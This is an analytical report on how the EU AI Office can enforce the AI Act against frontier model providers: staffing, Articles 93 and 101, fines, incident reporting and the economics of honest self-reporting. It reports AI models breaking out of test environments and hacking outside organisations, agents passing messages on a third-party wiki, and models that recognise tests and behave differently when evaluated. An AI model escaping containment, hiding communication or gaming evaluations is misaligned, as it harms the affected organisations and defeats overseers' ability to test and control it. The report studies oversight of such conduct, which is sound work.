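Three dedicated staff members receive all reports made through the AI Office's whistleblowing channel, according to *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) by AIWI, which supports whistleblowers in AI companies and advised the Office on the channel's policies. The Office aims to confirm receipt within seven days and to give an update on its investigation within three months, or six at most. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true, but not proof.

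Legal protection against retaliation is much more limited. It began only in August 2026 for breaches of the AI Act, and according to AIWI it covers people whose contracts are under EU law. An employee in California can use the tool but doesn't get this protection. Most leading Western developers are American, so many of the people who know most about their tests will have to rely on anonymity or whatever protection US law offers.

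### What the checks can still miss

The AI Office has few people for this work. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 staff, and by October a New York Times report, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, put the AI safety unit at about 40. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter assumed that 5 to 15 providers would have to write model reports, which would mean between two and seven of the 36 staff for each provider. They have to read reports on every new model and the regular updates, cover four main kinds of risk, and also run tests.

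In May 2026, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission that the Office's resources did not match its tasks. Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising these models by 2030. Outside experts could fill part of the gap, but he considers qualified independent evaluators even scarcer than the Office's own staff. The New York Times found that the Office was still building the technical expertise it needs.

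Before August, the AI Office could not require providers to give it access to their models. According to The Next Web, the Office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some of the most advanced ones, including Anthropic's Mythos. The Commission can now order a provider to give access, but its staff still need to know how to examine the model.

The law also has gaps. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear whether the rules covered the incident. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained that EU politicians had learned of the incident from a company blog.

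Insurance supervisors can inspect a company's premises. Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act give the Commission access to information and to the model, but do not mention entering a provider's offices or interviewing its staff. An official who spent a week with the testers might discover that they had stopped a worrying test early, which no one would think to ask about in a letter. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. Such teams would help the Commission discover omissions like this.

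More staff would not fully solve the problem of models that recognise tests. A model might refuse to answer a question about a pathogen because the neat scenario and invented laboratory look like a test, yet might help a real user with a messier request. The provider and the Commission could both run the test honestly and get the same wrong result. Repeating an evaluation is therefore a good way to catch a provider that lied about its results, but it is unlikely to reveal a flaw that both sets of tests share.

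Uuk argues that evaluators need more time and more sophisticated methods to deal with this possibility. Access to the weights could help, because it lets evaluators train the model further. Reading the model's reasoning could also help, but this may be getting harder. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become more difficult to monitor, and released the model anyway, relying mainly on its underlying alignment (how well its goals match what its developers intend).

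Even after a perfect evaluation, the Commission and the provider could disagree about whether a risk is acceptable. If the Commission found that the model gives working help in 2% of attempts, the provider could accept the figure but argue that its filters make the risk acceptable. Martino Lena wants the Office to publish a list of the points where developers make such value judgements and to require each provider to explain its choice at each point. The Office could then see, for example, that four companies count refusals as successes and a fifth does not, but it would still have to decide whether the fifth company's choice was good enough.

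## When can the Commission order changes, restrict a model or fine its provider?

If the European Commission finds a provider's risk assessment inadequate or its model too dangerous, it can request changes or the model's removal from the market under Article 93 of the AI Act. Under Article 101, it can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the provision that lets the Commission make a provider comply with its duties does not mention Article 55, which contains the duty to assess systemic risks. On a literal reading, the Commission can fine a provider for a poor risk assessment but cannot order a better one.

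### The measures in Article 93

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate":

- **(a)** measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- **(b)** mitigation measures, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level;
- **(c)** restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it.

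Although the Commission "requests" these measures, it can fine a provider that fails to comply, as *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on legal powers to halt AI systems, points out.

Suppose the Commission tests the model from the earlier example and finds that it gives working help with a dangerous pathogen in 2% of attempts. The Commission could request stronger filters or further safety training under point (b) without having to show that the provider broke a rule, because point (b) depends only on the risk. An honest provider with a dangerous model can therefore receive the same request as a dishonest one, much as an insurer with an excellent ORSA can receive an add-on for its flood risk.

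However, the concern must come from the Commission's own evaluation. Under point (b), even an alarming test log from a provider or memo from a whistleblower can only give the Commission a reason to start testing. Having to run its own evaluations is a real constraint for a unit with 36 staff.

Point (c) covers measures of very different severity. A provider might restrict a model to vetted laboratories, withdraw it by no longer supplying it, or recall it from customers who already use it. The provider can do any of these quickly if the model runs on its own servers, but if thousands of people have downloaded the weights, it can ask them to delete their copies and cannot force them to.

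The harshest point has the fewest conditions. It doesn't require an evaluation or a breach of any particular article. The Commission would still have to show that a recall was necessary and appropriate, which would be hard if a better filter would solve the problem.

### The missing Article 55

Article 53 mainly concerns documentation and copyright, and Article 54 requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there. The duties on systemic risk are in Article 55, which applies "in addition to" the other two. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) also places the substantial risk-management duties in Article 55 alone. Point (a) therefore does not seem to cover the systemic-risk duties.

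A provider might report at length on biological and cyber risks but omit loss of control, when the Commission has not tested the model and has no evidence that it is dangerous. Point (a) does not cover this breach. The Commission cannot use point (b) without an evaluation, and that point is about reducing a risk, whereas the Commission wants the missing analysis. Point (c) might allow a recall, but that would be absurdly disproportionate to the omission. An insurance supervisor would order the company to add the missing risk, as Finanstilsynet did with DSV Insurance.

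Lawyers do not seem to have published a view on this omission, and summaries of the law tend not to mention it. Christoph writes that the Commission can require a provider to comply with its obligations, without distinguishing between the articles. WSGR Data Advisor, a blog by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, lists a power to require "corrective or risk-mitigation measures". Both are short overviews and may not be meant to take a position on the wording.

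The drafters may have left Article 55 out of Article 93 on purpose. Changing how a model behaves is more intrusive than correcting its paperwork, so they may have wanted the Commission to test the model first. Or the omission may have been a mistake. Lawmakers left Article 93 unchanged when they amended many other parts of the Act in July 2026, but this is weak evidence that they approved of the gap, since they were mostly concerned with other rules.

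The Commission could argue for a broader reading, because it would be strange if it could order a small provider to write a missing copyright policy but could not order the provider of one of the world's most capable models to write a missing risk assessment. That provider would probably have the better argument in reply, which is that point (a) names only two articles and a company facing a fine should be able to rely on the text.

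### What the Commission can do about a poor report

The Commission can still raise the omission in a compliance dialogue, and many providers would presumably fix it then. If a provider refuses, the Commission can use Article 91 to request its analysis of loss of control. A provider that never did the analysis can truthfully say it has none, but that answer would be good evidence that it breached Article 55.

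Article 53 may also help the Commission a little. It requires technical documentation of how the provider tested the model and what the evaluations found. If those records are missing, the Commission can use point (a) to order the provider to produce them. It could not use the same power against a provider that fully documented a weak test.

After that, the Commission can fine the provider for breaching Article 55 without first requesting a measure. Article 101 contains no separate power to order the provider to end the breach, but the Commission must consider how long the breach has lasted when it sets the fine, so the provider has a reason to correct the report quickly.

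If a provider's model report is poor, the Commission can therefore talk to the provider, ask it questions and fine it, but may not be able to order it to correct the report, which is what an insurance supervisor would normally do first.

### Commitments that become binding

The AI Office may start a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting a measure. If the model carries systemic risk, the provider can use the dialogue to offer commitments to mitigate that risk. The Commission can then make the commitments binding by decision and declare that there are no further grounds for action.

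In the pathogen case, the provider might promise to install a second filter within 30 days and to block anonymous users from the model until the filter is in place. These steps become binding once the Commission adopts its decision. In return, the provider avoids a longer case.

Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where a company can end an investigation by offering to change its conduct, without a formal finding that it broke the law. He thinks early and transparent commitments could make the procedure a powerful tool. He warns that if the Commission accepts vague assurances, providers will conclude that it does not want a confrontation.

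Article 93 does not oblige the Commission to publish the commitments. The article also refers only to commitments to *mitigate* a risk. A provider could include a promise to run better tests in such a commitment, but a promise only to write a fuller report would fit the wording poorly.

A provider that breaks a binding commitment risks new fining proceedings. It is less clear whether the broken commitment is itself a ground for a fine. Article 101 allows fines for failure to comply with "a measure requested under Article 93", and the provider could argue that it offered the commitment without being asked. The European Commission's 2026 regulation on evaluations and fines refers to measures "requested" under the paragraph on commitments, which suggests that the Commission would reject that argument.

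### Blocking a model in an emergency

A dialogue or evaluation may take too long if a provider is about to release a dangerous model. Article 5(3) of Regulation 2026/1755 lets the Commission act faster. Before it opens fining proceedings, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to one.

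This power covers infringements of any part of the AI Act, so it partly fills the gap around Article 55. Suppose a tester sends the Commission logs showing that the model helped with the pathogen and that the provider released it without further tests. The Commission could stop sales before examining the model. It could not do this merely because a report omits a chapter, since it must also show urgency and a risk of serious damage.

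Article 5(3) sets no maximum duration for an interim measure. It also does not require the Commission to consult the provider first, though the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives companies a general right to be heard.

A provider would have a decent argument against such an order in court. The Commission adopted the regulation under Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the AI Act, which let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fining proceedings. The provider could argue that a sales ban is far more than a procedural detail. The Commission could reply that a fine after a disaster comes too late, and that Article 93 already allows it to restrict models. But under Article 93 it requests a restriction and can fine a provider that refuses, whereas under Article 5(3) of the regulation it orders one directly.

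It is also unclear what fine a provider would face for ignoring an interim measure. Article 101 does not mention such measures in its grounds for a fine, so the Commission might have to fine the provider for the original infringement instead.

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers think the Act does not cover testing. The Commission may therefore struggle to find an infringement involving a model that is still in testing.

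### The four grounds for a fine

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently:

1. infringed the relevant provisions of the Act;
2. failed to comply with a request for documents or information under Article 91, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
3. failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
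4. failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation under Article 92.

A poor risk assessment falls under the first ground because Article 55 is among the provisions a provider can infringe. But the Commission must show intent or negligence as well as the breach.

Negligence is much easier to prove than a lie, because the Commission would not have to show that anyone knew the model was dangerous. Article 55 of the AI Act requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art. If testers asked the model each pathogen question only once, although colleagues had warned them that it often succeeds on the third attempt, the Commission could call the test negligent.

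The Commission can fine a provider for a knowingly false report or for an over-optimistic one, as long as the optimism was negligent and led to a breach, so it doesn't have to tell the two apart before imposing a fine. The distinction would still matter for the size of the fine, because a deliberate lie is presumably more serious and deserves a larger one. If a provider used the best available methods and the model passed only because it detected that it was being tested, the Commission would struggle to show negligence.

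### Does a false model report count as misleading information?

A signatory of the Code sends its model report to the AI Office because it promised to, usually without a formal request. It is therefore unclear whether a provider that sends a false report has "supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" under the second ground.

A broad reading would cover any information that a provider gives the Commission, because the words about misleading information follow an "or" and do not repeat the condition that the information was requested.

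The narrow reading, which covers only answers to Article 91 requests, seems more likely. Both halves of the sentence are in the same point, and a model report does not come with the warning about fines that every Article 91 request includes. The Commission's own summary of Article 101 refers to providers that do not properly provide "requested information or documents", though the summary is not legally binding.

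The Commission can avoid the question with a short letter that formally requests the model report under Article 91 or asks the provider to confirm that no tester got working help with the pathogen. If the provider repeats the false statement, the second ground clearly applies. The Commission would be wise to send such a letter whenever a decision depends on one statement in a report.

Without that letter, the Commission would have to treat the false report as a breach of Article 55, which is possible but not always straightforward. A provider that hid the pathogen result and left the model unchanged has failed to mitigate the risk. But a provider that fixed the problem and then lied about ever having had it could argue that it met the Act's duty to assess and mitigate the risk, even though it broke its promise under the Code.

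### How large a fine can be

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher when turnover exceeds €500 million.

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| €50m | €1.5m | €15m | 30% |
| €500m | €15m | €15m | 3% |
| €2bn | €60m | €60m | 3% |
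| €20bn | €600m | €600m | 3% |

The €15 million figure mainly affects young companies that have trained a powerful model but sold little. They can face a much larger fine relative to their income than an established provider can, although every fine must be proportionate.

The maximum fine depends on the previous year's turnover, so it rises a year late when a provider grows quickly. If turnover doubles from €20 billion to €40 billion in a year, the maximum in the second year is still €600 million, or 1.5% of that year's turnover.

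Christoph puts 3% of turnover at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. He notes that the EU sets higher maximum percentages in its rules for online platforms (6%) and its data protection law (4%). He also gives a lower cap of 1% or €7.5 million for providers that withhold information or access, but Article 101 sets the same cap for all four grounds.

Even a €600 million fine might not make a provider withdraw its model. If the provider with €20 billion of turnover earned €3 billion a year from the model in the EU, paying the maximum fine would cost it less than leaving the market for a year. The Commission could presumably open a second case if the provider still refused, but it would have to repeat the procedure.

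A daily penalty would suit a continuing refusal better. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payment" once, in the sentence on setting the amount, but it doesn't explicitly empower the Commission to impose one on a model provider. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that lawmakers created that power in July 2026 for certain AI *systems*. The new Articles 75a to 75d cover products that a company builds on its own model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines, and they also let the Commission carry out inspections. The Commission may therefore have stronger tools against a company's chatbot than against the model behind it, but it cannot simply use them to enforce Article 55, which concerns the model.

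### Setting the amount

The Commission has a lot of discretion in setting fines below the cap. It must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and whether the fine is proportionate and appropriate. The Act does not set fixed amounts for particular failures, such as a late report or an omitted test.

The Commission must also take into account any commitments the provider made in a dialogue under Article 93 or in a code of practice. Article 101 does not specify whether these should raise or lower the fine, but presumably they help a provider that kept them. If OpenAI, which signed the Code, and Meta, which did not, both underestimated the same cyber risk, OpenAI could ask for a smaller fine on the grounds that it had otherwise followed the Code's testing rules. Meta could show that it took equivalent precautions, but it would have no Code commitments to cite.

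A signatory that ignored the Code should get much less credit. Its signature could help the Commission prove negligence, because the company cannot easily claim it didn't know what good testing required.

### From preliminary findings to court

The Commission can request information, test a model or request measures before it opens fining proceedings. Once proceedings are open, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and let the provider respond before imposing a fine.

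The provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing, and the Commission may ignore anything that arrives after the deadline. The reply must be correct, complete and not misleading, and no longer than 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each. Annexes containing test logs and other evidence do not count towards the limit if they are purely evidential and proportionate.

The provider can see the Commission's file only after it receives the preliminary findings. It then gets every document the findings mention, with business secrets and other confidential information blacked out. Named lawyers, economists and technical experts who are not the provider's employees can normally see the whole unredacted file, but they may not share its contents with the provider. If one of them takes a job with the provider or a competitor during the investigation or in the three years after it, the Commission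 must be told promptly and assured that the person no longer has the confidential documents.

Under the regulation, people who voluntarily give the Commission documents for a case agree that it may grant access to those documents. The provider's outside lawyers could therefore see a memo that identifies the tester who reported the pathogen results. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold or redact a document if disclosure would harm the person who submitted it more than it would help the provider's defence. A tester who reports anonymously and removes identifying details would depend less on that exception.

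If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must issue a decision closing the case. If a downstream company's complaint started the case, that company can comment before the decision. The Commission can later reopen the case, for instance if its decision relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, or if the systemic risk has changed significantly.

The Commission can fine a provider only within five years of the conduct, or of the end of the conduct if the breach continued. Each investigative step, such as a request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the five years. The total cannot exceed ten years, not counting court proceedings.

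If a provider gives a false answer on 1 March 2027, the Commission normally has until 1 March 2032 to fine it. If the Commission requests more documents in January 2031, the deadline moves to January 2036, and further steps could extend it to 1 March 2037 at the latest. Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it, and interruptions can extend that period too.

A provider can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can review both the fine's legality and its amount. The Court can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

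### Models that have until August 2027

Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with these duties, according to the European Commission.

WSGR Data Advisor recommends that providers identify which of their models benefit from this delay and document their reasoning. A company that sells both an older and a newer model could face a fine now over the newer model's risk assessment, although the same duty won't apply to the older model for several more months.

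## What has the AI Office done with its powers since August 2026?

By 6 December 2026, the only formal power the AI Office was publicly known to have used was the request for information. There had been no publicly reported model evaluation under Article 92, no ordered measure, no formal proceeding and no fine. The first proceedings may come soon against OpenAI and Anthropic, because both companies' models got into outside organisations' systems during testing.

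### The first requests for information

The Office sent its first requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler gives the date and the document's title, "Simple request for information". The date fits an interview published two days later, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, in which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, said the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. The later date of 1 September comes from a press briefing at which the Commission confirmed the requests, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

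Virkkunen said the Commission had asked developers of the most advanced models about three subjects. The first was how they protect a model and its physical infrastructure so that neither a person nor an AI can steal the model. The second was how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with safety recommendations from outside. The third was how they monitor the use of a model after release. Constantin reports that in October she added that the Commission's security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

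These questions are mostly about safeguards, so a provider could answer all of them well and still have tested its model poorly for dangerous abilities. But Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, so the Office may have asked about testing methods too.

The Commission also sent separate requests about copyright to more than 30 companies. The AI Act requires providers to publish a summary of the data used to train a model, and many had published very little or nothing. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the summary or had not answered its informal questions about copyright.

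News reports disagree about what the figure of 30 covers. *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems*, a Reuters report carried by Dunya News, applies it to the questions on safety and security, and places the copyright questions later. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, applies it to safety, security and training together. Euractiv's version seems the most plausible, because so few providers are likely to have systemic-risk duties. The Commission has not published the number or names of the companies that received the safety questions, but it has confirmed that some of the recipients are Chinese.

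Some leading developers received no safety questions in August. Virkkunen explained that the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with them for months. The news agency Agence Europe similarly reported that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal talks with the Office, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

This follows the Office's policy of talking first. In September the Commission said it was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, but did not say whether either had received a formal request. Oddly, the two companies with the best-known incidents may therefore have answered only informal questions in August and September.

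According to Euractiv, if a company ignored a formal request, the Commission would send a second one before it could fine the company for not answering.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission

The incidents of that summer were an early test of whether AI developers report bad news about themselves. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models hacked into three other organisations during cybersecurity tests. Two more incidents involving OpenAI's agents became public in September.

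| Incident | Who made it public | When the Commission learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face | Hugging Face on 16 July, without knowing whose models they were; OpenAI on 21 July | Before publication, according to the Commission, which gave no date |
| Anthropic models at three organisations | Anthropic on 30 July | Before publication, according to the Commission, which gave no date |
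| OpenAI agents on a wiki in Graz, Austria | OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September | By 7 September, when the Commission confirmed that it had a report |
| OpenAI agents at RubyGems, a library of software packages, in May | Outside researchers on 11 September | Not public |

On 31 July, a Commission official told reporters that both companies involved in the first two incidents had informed the Commission "bilaterally before they become public" (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The official expected the companies to send more information and left open whether the Commission would follow up formally.

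In OpenAI's case, "public" could refer to either of two dates. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face detected the attack itself, reported it to law enforcement and published a notice five days before OpenAI admitted its part. If OpenAI informed the Commission on 10 July, it reported an incident that the authorities might otherwise have missed, but if it did so on 20 July, it disclosed only that its models were responsible for an attack Hugging Face had already described.

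Brando Benifei complained about learning of the Hugging Face incident from a company blog. If he meant that every EU institution learned of it that way, the Commission's account contradicts him. But they could both be right if OpenAI told the Commission and the Commission did not tell Parliament. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Benifei also called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

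The Graz incident raises more doubt about how quickly OpenAI reports. OpenAI's agents had used the wiki as a message board, and Cornelißen cites a report in The Next Web that OpenAI's leadership had known about this for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. OpenAI may have told the AI Office as soon as its leaders knew and delayed only the public confirmation. But if it didn't tell the Office until September, it may have broken Article 55's rule against undue delay, provided that agents leaving messages on someone else's wiki count as a serious incident.

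Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, would not say when OpenAI's report had arrived. He said incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and that companies have to be precise about the measures they plan to take, which could be read as mild criticism.

The RubyGems attack may be the worst case for self-reporting, since the researchers published about four months after it happened. It is unclear when OpenAI noticed the attack, and it could not have reported it before then.

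In October, members of the AI Act's scientific panel told Virkkunen they feared that many incidents go unreported. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) takes this from Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which also reported the panel's worry that leading labs were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security.

Providers send model reports to the AI Office in confidence, so it is not public whether any of the incidents appeared in one. A model still in testing may not have a report yet, while an incident involving a model already on sale could have required an update to its report. The AI Office later asked both companies how they had changed their risk assessments in response to the incidents, which it probably would not have needed to do if their model reports had already explained this fully.

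### From a warning to formal questions

On 11 September, a journalist asked Regnier about the incidents with OpenAI's agents. He replied that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He said the Commission could evaluate models, demand that providers reduce risks and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall a model. According to Cornelißen, the Commission had not publicly mentioned recall in connection with actual incidents before. Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable.

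A recall would not fit these incidents very well. If the model that escaped was never on the market, there is nothing to recall, and withdrawing a released model would not make the company's test environment more secure. A request for better containment would address the problem more directly, but because containment is a mitigation measure, the Commission would first have to carry out an evaluation.

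The Commission then turned to formal questions. The Commission said it convened a special meeting of the scientific panel on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI that improves itself. The same day, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews reported that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient.

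The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, outlines the questions. The companies had to tell the Office about all instances in which their models had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices. The Commission also wanted information about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The panel contributed questions after its October meeting, so the Office may well have sent a second set after the one that dpa-AFX reported.

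Borak mentions hacking incidents involving Meta's models as well, but the Commission has not announced any similar questions to Meta.

Asking for *all* breaches was a good move. If a company lists four incidents and a whistleblower later reveals a fifth that the company knew about, the Commission could try to fine it for an incomplete answer. That would be much simpler than proving that the company's risk assessment was inadequate. The company might reply that the Commission had no right to ask about a model in testing.

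### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Whether the Commission can fine OpenAI or Anthropic may depend on what that exemption covers.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing. In his view, its drafters never imagined agents escaping from a test, and it is "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service because the agent got out. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, reaches a similar conclusion about the duty to report incidents. If they are right, anything OpenAI told the Commission about an unreleased model was voluntary under the Act.

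The Commission reads the exemption more narrowly. An official told Euronews anonymously that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official said this happened with Hugging Face, which operates globally. The incident affected customers in the EU. According to Euronews, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Virkkunen went further, telling Reuters that the Act covers a model's entire lifecycle.

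The virus comparison is a good argument that the law should cover an escape, but a weaker argument that it already does. The exemption depends on whether a company has placed the model on the market. An escaped model that damages a European company's servers has an effect in the EU, but nobody has offered it to customers there. For a purely experimental model, Scannell seems to have the better argument.

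The Commission has a stronger argument if the model was already on sale. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, points out that one of the OpenAI models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available as a product in Europe, so the duties in Article 55 applied to it. OpenAI might reply that it was testing a modified version, or using the model in a way that customers could not, but it could not simply argue that the model had not reached the market. It is less clear whether Anthropic's models were on sale when they got into the three organisations' systems.

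Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that people familiar with the matter suggested a third route to Bloomberg. The incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, even though the Act exempts research. For example, the Commission could ask whether OpenAI had considered that GPT-5.6 Sol might break out of a test environment. If OpenAI's risk assessment ignored that possibility, the Commission could treat the escape as evidence of an inadequate assessment, without having to treat the escape itself as the breach. The research exemption would still be an obstacle for a model that was not yet on sale.

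Timing could also be a problem, because both companies disclosed their main incidents before the Commission could impose fines. They could argue that it cannot fine conduct from before it had that power. The Commission could avoid much of this dispute by focusing on what the companies did after it gained the power, such as continuing to rely on a risk assessment that the incidents had shown to be wrong.

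### Pressure from Washington

Any case against OpenAI or Anthropic would be a case against an American company, and the EU and the United States were already arguing about technology. The EU fined large technology companies billions of euros in the week before the AI Act powers took effect. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*, notes that recent antitrust fines on American companies had annoyed President Trump.

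The US government had also shown that it could decide which models Europeans use. In June the Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models on national security grounds. Virkkunen responded that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). The Commission was still assessing the order's effect on European users and warned that such measures should not discriminate against partners.

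This gives the Commission some reason to be careful, but there is no public evidence that Washington has asked it to drop its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, or that the Commission has slowed down because of Trump. American authorities are also investigating both companies. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed a probe in September, and Axios reported that on 14 October, the day Euronews published its story, the FTC sent both companies demands for documents about safety incidents. That makes it harder for either company to present the European questions as hostility to American business.

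The Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections may also have eased the pressure. According to Uuk's summary, the Financial Times reported that the EU hoped a weakened Trump would make a global agreement on AI more likely. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss it with Congress but expected this to take time.

The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain called for much tougher enforcement in an open letter to EU leaders, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They asked the Commission to follow up its requests with the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare about themselves, including their evaluation results.

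### The position in December

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which it could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. The Commission has not opened the kind of proceeding that can end in a fine, though news reports often call these inquiries an investigation, which is fair in the everyday sense.

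ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September and was testing both. Its results could be useful to the AI Office, but ENISA is a separate agency, and nothing public suggests that the Commission ordered this access under Article 92. The Commission might have started its own evaluation without announcing it.

The AI Office has been preparing for such work. According to the European Commission, it has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation. McNeil reports that it was also adding 38 staff to monitor AI companies, and that the Commission reserves the right to interview companies' employees during investigations. Articles 91 and 92 do not mention interviews, but interviews would be valuable here because the people who ran the tests could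 say when they first noticed that a model had got out and whom they told.

Four months without a fine is not long by the standards of financial supervision. The Central Bank of Ireland fined PartnerRe's Irish insurer 17 months after the insurer reported a possible breach, and that case involved no comparable doubt about whether the law applied. Even if the Commission opens proceedings in December, the companies will have at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings, so a first fine before 2027 is almost impossible.

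## In theory, which penalties make a firm report its risks honestly?

A firm that cares only about money reports a hazard when it expects to lose more by staying silent. Under economic theory, penalties should therefore leave a firm much worse off if the authority catches it than if it reports the hazard itself. This works for hazards the firm already knows about. Getting it to look for others is harder and usually requires a separate penalty for failing to look.

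### The reporting inequality

Suppose the AI provider in the earlier example discovers the pathogen problem shortly before launch. If it tells the authority, it has to delay the launch while it fixes the problem, at a cost of €400 million. If it keeps quiet, it launches on time and may or may not get caught. Reporting is the cheaper choice when:

cost of reporting < chance of being caught × cost of being caught

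If the only sanction is a €600 million fine, the chance of being caught has to exceed 400 ÷ 600, or two thirds, which is very high when only a handful of testers know the secret. If the authority also makes the provider withdraw its model, at a cost of €3 billion, the provider stands to lose €3.6 billion, and the chance of being caught only has to exceed about 11%.

| Sanctions | Cost of reporting | Cost of being caught | Chance needed |
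|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fine if caught | €400m | €600m | 67% |
| Fine and withdrawal if caught | €400m | €3.6bn | 11% |
| Fine and withdrawal if caught, €200m fine if the provider reports | €600m | €3.6bn | 17% |
| Withdrawal either way, €600m fine if caught | €3bn | €3.6bn | 83% |

The threat of withdrawal encourages honest reporting only if a provider that reports can avoid withdrawal. In the last row, a provider that reports loses nearly as much as one that hides the problem, so it might as well hide the problem and hope not to be caught. The authority may still have to order the withdrawal if nobody can fix the model, since it can't leave a dangerous product on sale to reward honesty.

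The provider also has to believe the threat. If it thinks the authority would order a withdrawal in only one case in three, the expected cost of being caught falls to €1.6 billion, and the chance of being caught needed to deter it rises from 11% to 25%. Slow enforcement also weakens deterrence. If the provider discounts future costs at 10% a year and expects to be caught only after five years, €3.6 billion is worth about €2.2 billion today, which raises the chance needed from 11% to 18%.

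### Discounts for firms that come forward

An authority can also encourage reporting by lowering the sanction for people who report their own harmful acts. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows that this can deter such acts just as well and save money on enforcement.

Suppose 30 out of 100 companies break a rule. The authority examines a random 20% of all companies and fines every offender it finds €600 million, so an offender expects to pay 20% × €600 million = €120 million. The authority then offers to settle for €120 million with any company that reports itself, and promises not to examine it. Breaking the rule costs the same on average as before, so the same companies break it. But if all 30 offenders report, the authority examines only 20% of the other 70 companies, or 14 instead of 20. In practice, it would set the settlement slightly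 below €120 million so that offenders prefer to report.

The result assumes that a company knows it broke the rule, knows its chance of being caught and can pay the full fine. The basic model also assumes that examinations are always accurate, but Kaplow and Shavell show that errors make self-reporting more valuable. When examiners miss some offenders, the authority needs more examinations to deter the same number of companies, so it saves more each time an offender reports. The cost of processing reports reduces this saving and can cancel it.

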